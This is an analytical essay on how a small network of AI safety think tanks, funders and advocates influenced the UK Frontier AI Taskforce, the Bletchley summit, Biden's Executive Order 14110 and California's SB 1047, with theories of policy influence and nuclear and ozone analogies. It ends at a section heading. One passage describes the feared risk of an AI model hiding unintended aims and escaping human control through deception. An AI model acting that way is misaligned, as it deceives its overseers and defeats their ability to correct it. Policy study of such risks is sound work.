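# Policy entrepreneurs and small expert networks in early AI safety policy

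## The people, the organisations and the four policies

In 2023 and 2024, officials in London, Washington and Sacramento took up a worry, until then held mostly by researchers and philanthropists, that the most advanced AI systems might eventually cause mass deaths or even human extinction. People in the field call the risk of harm on this scale "catastrophic risk", and they call the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time "frontier AI". A few dozen people in think tanks, foundations, advisory posts and campaign groups had urged governments to take this worry seriously. They formed only a loose network, with no common leadership. How much they shaped what the governments did, and how long their influence lasted, is disputed.

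Two terms from political science describe the people in this section. A policy entrepreneur spends time, money or reputation to get a government to adopt a particular proposal. An epistemic community, as Peter Haas defined it, is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, tests of what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy aim.

### The four policies

The dispute is about four policies. On 24 April 2023, ministers under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak committed a first £100 million to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which they had announced the month before (UK government, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, 2023). A foundation model is a large AI system, like the one behind ChatGPT, that can do many different tasks. By 7 September the body had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in its first progress report it described its work as evaluating risk at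 the frontier of AI (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Two months later the government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where delegates agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on AI, two days before the summit opened. In California, State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a bill covering developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and gave his reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024).

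| Policy | Date | Maker | Main content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Frontier AI Taskforce | Announcement March 2023; first funding 24 April 2023; new name 7 September 2023 | Sunak government | £100 million at the start; a team of AI researchers inside government to test advanced models | UK government; Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Bletchley Park summit | 1–2 November 2023 | Sunak government as host | A declaration on the risks of frontier AI and a promise of further summits | UK government |
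| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | President Biden | Eight principles for AI; a duty on companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Federal Register |
| SB 1047 | Proposal 7 February 2024; veto 29 September 2024 | Senator Wiener; Governor Newsom vetoed it | Safety protocols, a shutdown capability and yearly outside audits for the largest models | AGORA; Newsom |

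The figure 10^26 is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model, and a limit of this kind is called a compute threshold. Biden set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Above either threshold, a company had to tell the government its training plans, who held the finished model and how they protected it, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Biden did not require companies to get permission to build or release a model. Wiener's bill went further and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from a model acting with little human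 supervision. It applied only to models that had also cost more than $100 million to train.

The four policies differed in form and in how much of their content concerned catastrophe. The taskforce was an organisation with a budget, the summit produced a political promise without legal force, the order bound federal agencies and some companies until a later president withdrew it, and the bill never became law. SB 1047 was almost entirely about catastrophe, while safety and security was one of eight principles in Biden's order, which also covered competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad.

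### The cast

The money came mainly from two funders. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, reports that it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It has worked closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. AI safety is one of several causes it funds, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy also lists global health, animal rights and the effective altruism community. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund", helps donors decide where to give. It began in 2019 with about $2 million that traced back to the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn.

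Research groups turned worries about AI safety into proposals that officials could use. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began in Oxford, studies how to regulate advanced AI. *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024) was a background briefing for a roundtable where GovAI and the think tank Demos brought together government leaders, AI experts, companies and civil society. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a London think tank that focuses on extreme risks. In Washington, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University analyses technology and national security. RAND is a much older non-profit with long ties to American defence policy.

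Advocates campaigned more openly. The Center for AI Safety does research and supports policymakers, and its political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047. (In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes it.) The other sponsors were Encode, a youth-led group then called Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which came from outside the AI safety world. The Future of Life Institute published the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

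Other people went into government. When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the taskforce, the responsible department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April. Eleven weeks later the Frontier AI Taskforce had staff from Redwood Research (an AI safety laboratory), the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, as well as from DeepMind and Microsoft. Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped to plan the research.

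Some influential people did not belong to this network. Hogarth was a technology investor, and the government had him agree to sell personal holdings in companies that build foundation models, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Matt Clifford, who advised on setting up the taskforce and then represented Sunak in preparing the summit, had co-founded an investment firm, Entrepreneur First. Counting everyone who turned out to be influential as a member of the network would make the claim that the network was influential true by definition.

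### Why they feared catastrophe

The fear begins with how companies make these systems. Developers train a model on a great deal of data with a great deal of computing power, and more computing power generally yields a more capable model, as Seger explains. The model therefore gains abilities that its developers did not specifically choose and cannot fully list beforehand. The governments at Bletchley agreed that the capabilities are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

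Some of those abilities could kill people if misused. A model that helps a biologist design a protein may also help an amateur design a pathogen, and one that finds flaws in software can find them for a thief. Biden's order defines the models of concern partly by whether they could make it easier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or enable powerful automated cyberattacks. It also lists a third danger, that a model could escape human control through deception. This could happen without a malicious user. If training leaves a model with aims that its makers did not intend, and the model is capable enough to hide them, people might discover the problem only when they can no longer correct it. Current and former AI company employees warned of this in an open letter in June 2024, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection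 quoted at the start of its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024).

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, led many in the network to give this possibility priority over harms already under way. Some of its philosophers argued for longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions. On that view, the loss from human extinction goes far beyond the deaths of everyone now alive, because extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and even a small chance of it deserves a lot of effort. According to an October 2026 explainer by the news agency AFP, published in The Standard, the concern also has roots in rationalism, an online movement whose central figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, began warning in the 2000s that an AI far cleverer than people might kill everyone.

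If abilities are hard to predict and some are dangerous, the policies follow fairly directly. Models should be tested before release, starting with those trained on the most computing power. The last step is the weakest, because a person can accept the danger and still reject a threshold based on computing power. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because, he wrote, smaller specialised models may prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered.

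Officials did not need to believe that AI posed an existential threat in order to act. In August 2023 a House of Commons committee listed twelve challenges for AI governance, starting with bias and privacy and ending with the existential challenge. It attributed the existential concern to "some people" and argued that, if they might be right, governance should protect national security.

### Three claims in one

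"A small network shaped AI policy" runs together three claims, and the evidence for one often does duty for the others.

The mildest claim is that the network's members had access, and appointment notices and guest lists confirm it. The taskforce's first advisory board included Paul Christiano, co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The taskforce also took on as partners ARC Evals, a group that tests models for catastrophic risks, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and a RAND team under Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton. But others had access too. Three of the board's seven members were national security officials. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees includes 46 academic and civil society bodies, seven of which were the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI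 Safety, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, GovAI, the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and RAND. The AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which concentrate on present-day harms, also had places, as did 40 industry bodies, half of them with American headquarters according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Encode is not on the list, yet it co-sponsored a major bill the next year.

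Access cannot show whether the network supplied the ideas or the text, which is a stronger claim. UK officials wrote the discussion paper *Frontier AI* for the summit and thanked a review panel that included Christiano and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The panel also included Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about existential risk, and the officials noted that the reviewers "only provided comments for consideration". Proving authorship requires dated documents that share something distinctive, such as an unusual phrase or number. The figure 10^26 appears in both Biden's order and Wiener's bill, which is good evidence that the bill's drafters followed the order or drew on the same source, but not evidence of who first proposed the number to the White House.

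The claim people usually care about is the strongest one, that the outcome would have been different without the network. The law professor Kevin Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, shows how easily this claim is confused with the weaker ones. He saw the community's influence in a section on AI risks in a Senate working group's roadmap, though the senators might have included one anyway. He also judged that the community's early efforts had failed, because the call for a moratorium had not slowed the AI companies. That is a fair test of power over companies but a weak test of power over governments, which can change their policies while the companies carry on much as before.

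### Three ways to measure influence

Political scientists have methods for assessing these claims, and a small example shows how their results can differ. Suppose parents at a school ask the town council for a crossing, a lower speed limit, a wider pavement, a speed camera and a parking ban on the road outside. A year later the council has delivered the first three.

Preference attainment counts how many of an actor's stated demands appear in the final policy. The parents score three out of five. The method takes little work and needs only public documents, but it cannot show whether a group persuaded policymakers or was lucky, and a group can raise its score by asking for things that would have been adopted anyway.

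Process tracing tests a causal claim by checking the record for evidence of each step the claim implies. If the parents caused the crossing, their letter must have reached the council before the engineers drew the plans. A plan that predates the letter would refute the claim. A plan that puts the crossing at an odd spot only the parents had suggested would strongly support it. Proof that an official opened the letter would add almost no support, since officials open letters from everybody.

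Counterfactual influence is the difference between the policy the council adopted and the one it would have adopted without the parents. If the council gave every school in town a crossing and a lower speed limit that year, the parents' real effect was the pavement, one change out of five. Influence can also exceed attainment. If the council had been planning a lorry route past the school, and the parents had stopped it but won nothing else, their influence would be large even though their attainment was zero.

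When parents campaign to a council about a school, researchers can't observe what the council would have decided without them, so they look for a comparable school where no one campaigned. Such a comparison is hard to find for AI policy because governments everywhere encountered ChatGPT at about the same time and the network's members were working in several capitals at once.

### What it means for influence to last

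Durability can be divided in a similar way, into the survival of the body, the rule and the aim. The body survives if an organisation keeps its staff, money and task, even under another name. The rule survives if the legal text, or something made under it, is still binding. The aim survives if officials still use their powers to reduce catastrophic risk.

A policy can pass one test and fail another. Britain's AI Security Institute presents the taskforce's *First Progress Report* on its own website as a record of "our first 11 weeks", which suggests it regards itself as the same body. Biden's order failed the test for rules when President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to the US Code on CounselStack, a legal database. The revocation left open what would happen to the policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under the order, and Trump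 told his advisers to review all of them in a further order published that month (Federal Register, 2025). SB 1047 never became a rule, yet Newsom wrote in the same veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

The aim is the hardest of these to judge, and it can change without a change of government. In April 2023, Sunak's ministers described the taskforce largely in terms of "sovereign" capability, productivity and better public services, with safety as the way to win public trust. By September, under the same prime minister, its chair was writing about threats from software and biology. What the staff test and what the budget funds are better evidence of the aim than official language, because a government can keep a phrase and drop the work, or continue the work under a more popular name.

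## Theory: what policy entrepreneurs and expert communities can be expected to achieve

Political scientists have studied what small groups can do to influence policy since the 1980s, mostly in cases unrelated to computing. They disagree about when such groups matter and why their influence fades. Their work bears on part of the question of whether a few dozen people could have influenced three governments on AI. It helps a researcher decide what to look for, because if a theory is right about AI, some kinds of evidence should appear in the records and others should not. The theories cannot settle who influenced the Bletchley summit or Biden's order.

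### Policy windows

In the late 1970s, John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described policymaking as three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix, perhaps because a statistic has worsened or a bridge has collapsed. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and think tanks write proposals and criticize one another's, often for years before anyone powerful takes an interest. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration and shifts in the public mood. Occasionally the three come together, and officials have a recognized problem, a developed proposal and a political reason to act. Kingdon called this short period a policy window.

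In Kingdon's account, policy entrepreneurs notice the policy window and push a proposal through it. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, summarize what they need to succeed: a persuasive story about the problem, a moment when policymakers will listen, and a solution prepared before they draw attention to the problem, rather than after a government asks for one. If the network worked this way, its proposals should predate political interest in them, and drafts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 should resemble what governments adopted a year later.

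ChatGPT's release only partly fits Thomas Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, which Petridou and colleagues use. Such an event is sudden and rare, does harm or suggests greater harm to come, concentrates that harm on a place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. ChatGPT was sudden, and everybody heard about it at once, but it killed nobody and devastated no particular town or trade. A flood needs little interpretation, whereas anyone who wanted ChatGPT to count as a warning of catastrophe had to argue for that reading against people who saw a productivity tool or a source of biased text. Petridou and colleagues note that calling something a crisis is itself a political act. Policy entrepreneurs therefore have more to do after an event like ChatGPT's release than after a flood.

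In *Policy entrepreneurship and policy change*, Mintrom and Norman wanted to build entrepreneurs into the broader theories of policy change, because scholars had studied them closely but seldom used them to explain change. They describe four activities. Entrepreneurs learn what the people around them want. They define problems, choosing facts that make an issue look urgent and look like the responsibility of the official they are addressing. They build teams, since a proposal with a single champion is likely to fail when that person changes jobs. And they lead by example, doing on a small scale what they want the government to do on a large one. The testing group ARC Evals did this when it examined GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released the model in March 2023, which gave people who wanted governments to test models an example to cite.

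None of these activities gives entrepreneurs a vote. They can mostly affect which problem officials think they have and which policy tool officials choose. Their influence can also end without anyone refuting their argument. In Kingdon's account, policy windows close when officials feel they have dealt with the matter, when they fail once and won't spend more effort on it, when the triggering event drops out of the news, or when a sympathetic minister leaves office.

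### Why governments listen to experts

A policy entrepreneur does not need special knowledge, but the members of what Peter Haas called an epistemic community owe their influence to it. *Introduction* (Haas 1992), the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, gives four marks of such a community: shared values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim.

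Cholera shows how much shared causal beliefs matter. Doctors all wanted to prevent deaths, but until the late 1890s they disagreed about whether a microbe or foul vapours caused the disease. According to *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013), governments could adopt international sanitary guidelines for the first time once doctors agreed.

Haas thought governments listen to such groups mainly because of uncertainty. He borrowed Alexander George's definition of uncertainty, in which decision makers lack information about the situation or the general knowledge needed to predict what each course of action would do. Ordinary politics works badly in those conditions. A minister who can't tell who will win and lose from a policy can't tell who her allies are, and the department's standing procedures may not fit the case. She may not even know what is in her country's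 interest. Experts can then supply facts and, by explaining causes, also suggest what the government ought to want.

On Haas's theory, experts' influence should begin where officials know least and be greatest on questions on which no official has yet formed a view. Britain fit these conditions well in the spring of 2023, when the department responsible for AI had one researcher experienced in frontier AI.

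However, Haas also noted that leaders sometimes know what they want and consult experts to justify it, or to have someone to blame if the policy goes wrong. A prime minister who wanted a summit to raise Britain's standing would have invited much the same experts as one whom the experts had persuaded, so access records can't distinguish the two cases. The policy's content might be more informative, because Haas argued that experts brought in for political reasons sometimes push a policy further than the leaders intended. Provisions that served the experts' aims but not the politicians' would therefore be better evidence of the experts' influence.

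Haas thought experts' influence on policy was limited. When the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, he wrote, politics tends to decide the issue. He reported that studies of scientists' effect on American policy had found at best "only slight and transitory influence". He also held that members of an expert community would withdraw from a debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. For this reason, and because of the members' shared values, he insisted that such communities were "not merely policy entrepreneurs".

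Cross argued that scholars, who had mostly asked whether an epistemic community existed, should ask how strong it was. She hypothesized that more cohesive communities are more persuasive, and proposed four ways to measure cohesion: how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, whether they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture. Her best example comes from the European Union, where senior military officials often skip a meeting when their capitals have sent them rigid instructions that break with the group's consensus, and have a deputy read the instructions out.

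The AI safety network scores unevenly on this scale. Many members came to the subject through effective altruism, which gave them a common culture and plenty of reasons to meet, but they had no common training. As Frazier observed, people join by sharing a set of concerns, and the members range from computer scientists to law professors. Cross, however, thinks professionalism holds these communities together, and she warns that experts lose authority if their policy goals seem to come from anything other than their expertise. A group bound by a moral movement may be as cohesive as one bound by a profession but easier to discredit, because opponents can attack the movement without discussing the evidence.

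### Rival coalitions and quiet politics

Some critics doubt that experts persuade by knowledge at all. Cross reports James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop's argument that experts inevitably get drawn into political activism and end up bargaining like everybody else. Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework, developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith, is built on roughly this picture. In the framework, the actors in a policy area form two or more coalitions, each a mix of officials, researchers, journalists and lobbyists who hold similar beliefs and coordinate to some degree over a decade or longer. They will compromise on details, such as the exact number in a threshold, but they rarely give up their basic view of the problem, and evidence changes their minds slowly and mostly on such details.

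Large policy changes therefore tend to come from outside the policy area, when an election or an economic shock shifts power from one coalition to another. For AI, this implies that we should expect a victory for the network to provoke organised opposition with its own scientists, and a change of government to undo more policy than any new finding does.

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also thought experts do better where they have respected quantitative data and where the issue concerns natural systems more than social ones. AI risk fits neither condition well. The compute threshold may have appealed to officials partly because it gave them a quantity they could put in a rule when no one had a reliable measure of danger.

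Public attention also matters, and Pepper Culpepper makes the clearest prediction about it. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) he compared fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. When few voters were following, managers usually got the rules they wanted, because legislators and reporters depended on them for expertise and much of the work took place in informal committees where they had seats. When voters started to care, politicians had reason to defy the managers. Haas recorded a similar pattern among officials who cooperate across borders, whose links weakened as their issues became more prominent and more like high politics.

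In 2023 a great many people had heard of ChatGPT, but hardly any had a view on reporting thresholds, so the details of AI policy still drew little public attention. Culpepper's theory gives the network an advantage in that situation, but only by analogy, since the winners in his cases were companies. AI companies had more expertise and money than any think tank. If the network and the companies wanted the same thing, as they did to some extent over testing, a researcher cannot credit the network with the result merely because it took part. Cases where the two wanted different things are better evidence of the network's own influence.

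### What makes a reform last

Getting a policy adopted does not ensure that it lasts. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) followed American reforms for years after Congress passed them. Congress closed many tax loopholes in 1986 and then gradually let new ones in, but airline deregulation, which Congress began in 1978, lasted. Patashnik argued that deregulation survived because it destroyed the old arrangement and gave people a stake in the new one. Congress abolished the agency that had set fares, and airlines rebuilt their routes and businesses around the open market, so going back would have hurt them. The tax reform left the committees and lobbyists in place and gave its widely scattered beneficiaries no reason to organise.

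Political scientists call the general mechanism policy feedback. A policy creates staff and beneficiaries who later defend it, and expectations that help protect it. Andrea Campbell found a classic example in American pensions. Social Security gave older people money, free time and a reason to watch Congress, and they became a group that politicians were afraid to oppose.

Experts can get a weaker version of this from a bureaucracy. Haas argued that an epistemic community can institutionalise its influence by gaining posts and power in national administrations and international secretariats, and that a group of advisers, once in place, tends to remain until a new crisis casts doubt on its advice. There is some disagreement about whether the experts themselves stay influential. William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis found that the specialists who persuaded governments to include services in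 world trade talks became less influential once governments had accepted the idea. Cross thinks a cohesive community can last longer than that, because uncertainty is the normal condition of international politics and new questions keep arising. The two positions are compatible if one separates the people from the idea, since services stayed in the trade rules after governments had stopped needing the specialists.

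Patashnik's argument suggests that the policies of 2023 and 2024 are more likely to last if people would lose money or jobs when the government reversed them. A testing institute has employees, equipment and agreements with companies. A duty to file reports has few defenders, because companies pay to comply and the public that benefits doesn't know the duty exists. The institute should therefore outlast the duty, although its employees may defend their jobs more stubbornly than its original purpose.

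### Two treaties with different lifespans

Two cases from Haas's special issue have become the standard examples of what experts can do, and they ended differently.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, studied the American scientists and strategists who worked out the theory of nuclear arms control. Many of the physicists had worked on wartime weapons projects, and several of the economists and strategists worked at RAND. Their central idea was that a purely defensive weapon can make both countries less safe. Suppose two countries can each destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither gains by attacking. One then builds a missile shield that is too leaky to stop a full attack but might stop the few missiles that survive a surprise strike. That country now has slightly more reason to strike first, and the other, knowing this, builds more missiles to get through.

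Advisers reached this view partly through failed attempts to find a defence. Jerome Wiesner, staff director of a study for President Eisenhower, recalled that the work convinced him that protecting the American people in a global nuclear war was not feasible. The American government adopted the experts' ideas as its basis for negotiation, Soviet officials came to accept them, and in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which tightly limited missile defences.

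Adler's account fits the picture of experts who teach governments what their interests are, but with two complications. He found that the community was really several factions with common ground against intellectual and policy rivals, and that the government had chosen which experts to listen to. The rivals, who thought a nuclear war could be fought and survived, never went away. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002, after thirty years. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and supporters of missile defence worried more about North Korea and Iran.

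The ozone case began in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. In his study of the case for the special issue, Haas described an expert community that claimed authority from atmospheric science and helped identify specific policies for governments to adopt. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and have tightened it repeatedly since. It is still in force, and every member of the United Nations has joined it.

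The most obvious difference is in industry's interests. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, was developing substitutes, and once it expected to sell them, a worldwide ban on CFCs was good for its business. In the case of missile defence, contractors stood to gain if the treaty ended, and nobody profited from going without missile defences.

The harm was also easier to see. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and anyone could follow the readings from year to year. Governments signed the protocol before scientists had established what was causing the Antarctic loss, so proof did not produce the agreement. The measurements mattered more afterwards, when governments used them to justify stricter limits and, later, when they showed recovery. By contrast, the ABM Treaty's benefit was the absence of a war, which its opponents could credit to American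 strength or luck.

Both the ABM Treaty and the Montreal Protocol had supporting institutions, but the Protocol gave its experts permanent work. The ABM Treaty had a standing commission in which the two sides discussed compliance. Under the Protocol, scientific panels report regularly to the members, who can speed up the phase-out of listed chemicals without negotiating a new treaty. A fund pays poorer countries to comply, and trade restrictions penalise countries that stay outside. A government that left the Protocol would lose something at once, whereas the United States could leave the ABM Treaty with six months' notice.

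The two cases differ in at least three ways, so no one can say which difference explains their outcomes. A fourth difference is that a treaty between two countries ends when one leaves. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of cooperation between the United States and Russia on nuclear security in the 1990s, adds a little evidence. It traces several programmes to a network of scientists and strategists, and many of those programmes also faltered. Nuclear experts seem to have been better at starting cooperation than at protecting it from high politics.

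AI safety policy in 2023 was more like the ABM Treaty than the ozone treaty. The feared harm was hypothetical, success would be invisible, and companies would mostly save money if the rules went away. People in the network noticed the nuclear parallel. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *linkpost the emergence of cooperation*, recommended Adler's article and called its scientists and strategists "in many ways similar to the EA community". It concluded that communities of experts can greatly influence powerful institutions. That was true when the treaty was signed in 1972, but the post leaves out the US withdrawal in 2002.

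### Whether AI safety experts were an epistemic community

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, applied these ideas to AI three years before the Bletchley summit. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) covers a wider group than the network, including academics, company researchers, campaigners and some other technology workers. Its examples from 2013 to 2019 include the campaign against autonomous weapons, an open letter on safe and beneficial AI with more than 8,000 signatures, and the protest by Google employees before the company decided not to renew a Pentagon contract called Project Maven. Belfield thought the community's power came from its coherent culture and from its scarce skills, since companies competing for researchers could not easily ignore them.

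He judged the community's prospects by five conditions from Cross's review. He found that the issue was uncertain and prominent, that the community was well connected to decision makers, and that there was a reasonable amount of data on matters such as bias and error rates. Its members were also intervening early, while the terms of debate were open, and were more cohesive than their opponents. He expected some of these advantages to fade as the novelty wore off, the terms of debate hardened and the subject became more political. The window of influence "may be shrinking, but it is unlikely to close", he wrote, partly because technical breakthroughs, such as language models, would keep presenting governments with new problems. He was unsure whether the community would stay cohesive.

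This document is useful because Belfield made his predictions in advance. He was right that language models would reopen questions, though he did not foresee how abruptly. His doubt about cohesion also looks justified. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, publicly dismissed the fear.

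Whether AI experts met Haas's four criteria depends on whose beliefs one examines. The network's members had shared principles, since they agreed that preventing a catastrophe deserved priority, but AI scientists as a whole had no such agreement. Many who studied discrimination or surveillance thought talk of extinction diverted attention from people companies were already harming.

Members of the network broadly shared the causal belief that more computing power leads to more capable AI, which could in turn lead to a loss of human control. Most AI scientists accepted the first link but disagreed with one another about the second.

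Shared notions of validity were the weakest point even inside the network. Atmospheric chemists who disagreed could take measurements with a balloon, but in 2023 tests for dangerous capabilities were new, and researchers had no accepted way to estimate the probability of a disaster from a test score. Haas suggested identifying a community's members by checking whether the key variables and equations in their models agree. AI safety researchers had no common model, and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed enormously.

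They also did not share a single policy project. The Future of Life Institute wanted a pause of at least six months, while others wanted testing and reporting rules that companies could accept. Frazier wrote that the community's future impact would depend partly on whether it settled on a specific agenda, which implies that it had not done so by the spring of 2024.

On a strict reading, then, AI scientists were not an epistemic community about catastrophic risk in 2023, and the network was at most a partial one. Others have applied the term more generously, and the ethnographers Frazier quotes use it without reservation. Adler's case gives them some support, because the arms controllers were also split into factions and still shaped a treaty. But the reasoning becomes circular if a researcher counts as members only those who believe in the danger, because the shared belief is then guaranteed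 and Haas's test excludes no one. Haas also required an authoritative claim to knowledge, which has to be recognized by people who were not already convinced. Some members, such as Bengio, had ample recognition of this kind, but many of the policy staff did not.

Sabatier's framework fits the evidence better. Officials in 2023 heard from several coalitions, each with reputable scientists. Haas himself expected politics to decide the outcome when experts are divided like this, so the network's influence should have depended heavily on which experts' views suited a particular government.

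### Explaining success after the fact

One fair criticism of these theories is that they can explain any outcome once it has happened. If fifty groups each keep a proposal ready and events open a window for three of them, a historian who studies those three will find patience, preparation and good contacts in each, but would have found the same in many of the other forty-seven. Petridou and colleagues partly concede this, noting that scholars often use the entrepreneur as a residual variable, crediting individuals with whatever change their other explanations do not cover, and that nobody can know in advance whether an event will become a focusing event.

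Cross's review of the literature on epistemic communities has a similar weakness. It lists twelve conditions that help experts persuade, and a determined researcher could find several of them in almost any case. Some are also in tension, since one scholar expects experts to do well when an uncertain issue is politically prominent and others expect this in technocratic settings away from public argument. Case selection makes the problem worse. Anthony Zito admitted that he had deliberately chosen an easy test in his study of European acid rain policy.

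Researchers can apply the theories more strictly. Haas asked them to compare countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, and to compare the periods before, during and after its activity. He also asked them to identify the plausible outcomes that the community's influence had ruled out. His special issue included a hard case, G. John Ikenberry's study of the economists who planned the post-war settlement. They reached agreement only on matters removed from day-to-day politics.

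That reply justifies using the theories as tools, though it doesn't make them good for forecasting specific events. Nobody could have used them in 2021 to predict that ChatGPT would appear the following year, or that a British prime minister would decide to hold a summit on AI. They can predict what tends to happen under given conditions, provided one writes down beforehand what would count as failure. The table does this for the policies of 2023 and 2024. Several of its predictions conflict, which helps because evidence that supports one theory may then count against another.

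| Theory | When influence begins | What form it takes | What ends it | What would count against it here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy windows (Kingdon) | Suddenly, after an event the network did not cause | Governments adopt proposals that already existed | Attention moves on, officials feel they have acted, or allies leave office | Proposals written only after governments had asked for them |
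| Policy entrepreneurship (Mintrom and Norman) | When individuals recast the problem and assemble a team | The choice of problem and of policy tool | The team disperses or a rival definition of the problem wins | The same policy in places where no entrepreneur was at work |
| Epistemic communities (Haas) | When officials are uncertain and experts agree | New ideas about what the state's interest is, then posts in government | Experts split, or a crisis discredits their advice | Experts influential only where they endorsed what leaders already wanted |
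| Cohesion (Cross) | When a close-knit group with recognised expertise speaks with one voice | Steady persuasion, often from inside government | Internal division, or loss of professional standing | A divided network doing as well as a united one |
| Advocacy coalitions (Sabatier) | When an outside shock strengthens one coalition | Policy that reflects the winning coalition's core beliefs | An election or shock that strengthens its rivals | Policy that changes with the evidence and survives a change of government intact |
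| Quiet politics (Culpepper) | While few voters follow the details | Technical rules written by those with expertise, companies above all | Public attention, which gives politicians reason to defy the experts | The network winning against company opposition, or gaining from publicity |
| Reform durability and policy feedback (Patashnik, Campbell) | After adoption, as people acquire a stake in the policy | Staff, budgets and beneficiaries that defend it | Repeal before anyone depends on it, or a new task for the same staff | Reporting rules without beneficiaries outlasting institutes with staff |

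## Sequence of events: the UK taskforce and the Bletchley Park summit

Dated documents can rule out some claims about who influenced British AI policy in 2023, but they are much less useful for confirming one. Relevant events happened almost every week that spring, so nearly any decision ministers made came shortly after something the network had done.

The table lists the main decisions. The fourth column shows who had the formal power to stop each one, whether or not anyone wanted to.

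| Date in 2023 | Decision | Who announced it | Who could have stopped it | Warnings and briefings by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Create a taskforce on foundation models | Sunak's government | Sunak or the Treasury | No public campaign for it by the network |
| 29 March | Publish a white paper without new laws | Michelle Donelan, technology secretary | Sunak or the cabinet | Pause letter, a week earlier |
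| 24 April | Give the taskforce its first £100 million | Sunak and Donelan | Sunak or the Treasury | Hogarth's essay |
| 24 May | Meet the heads of three AI companies | Sunak and the companies | Either side | No major new one |
| 7 June | Host a global summit on AI safety | Sunak | Sunak, or other governments by staying away | Extinction statement, 30 May |
| 18 June | Make Hogarth chair of the taskforce | Sunak and Chloe Smith, standing in for Donelan | Sunak or Smith | No major new one |
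| 7 September | Rename it the Frontier AI Taskforce | Hogarth and the technology department | Sunak or Donelan | Think tank briefing at No. 10 |
| September | Limit the summit to frontier AI | The technology department | Sunak | The same briefing |
| 2 November | Turn the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute | Sunak | Sunak or the Treasury | Members of the network now on the taskforce's staff |

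### A taskforce for national capability

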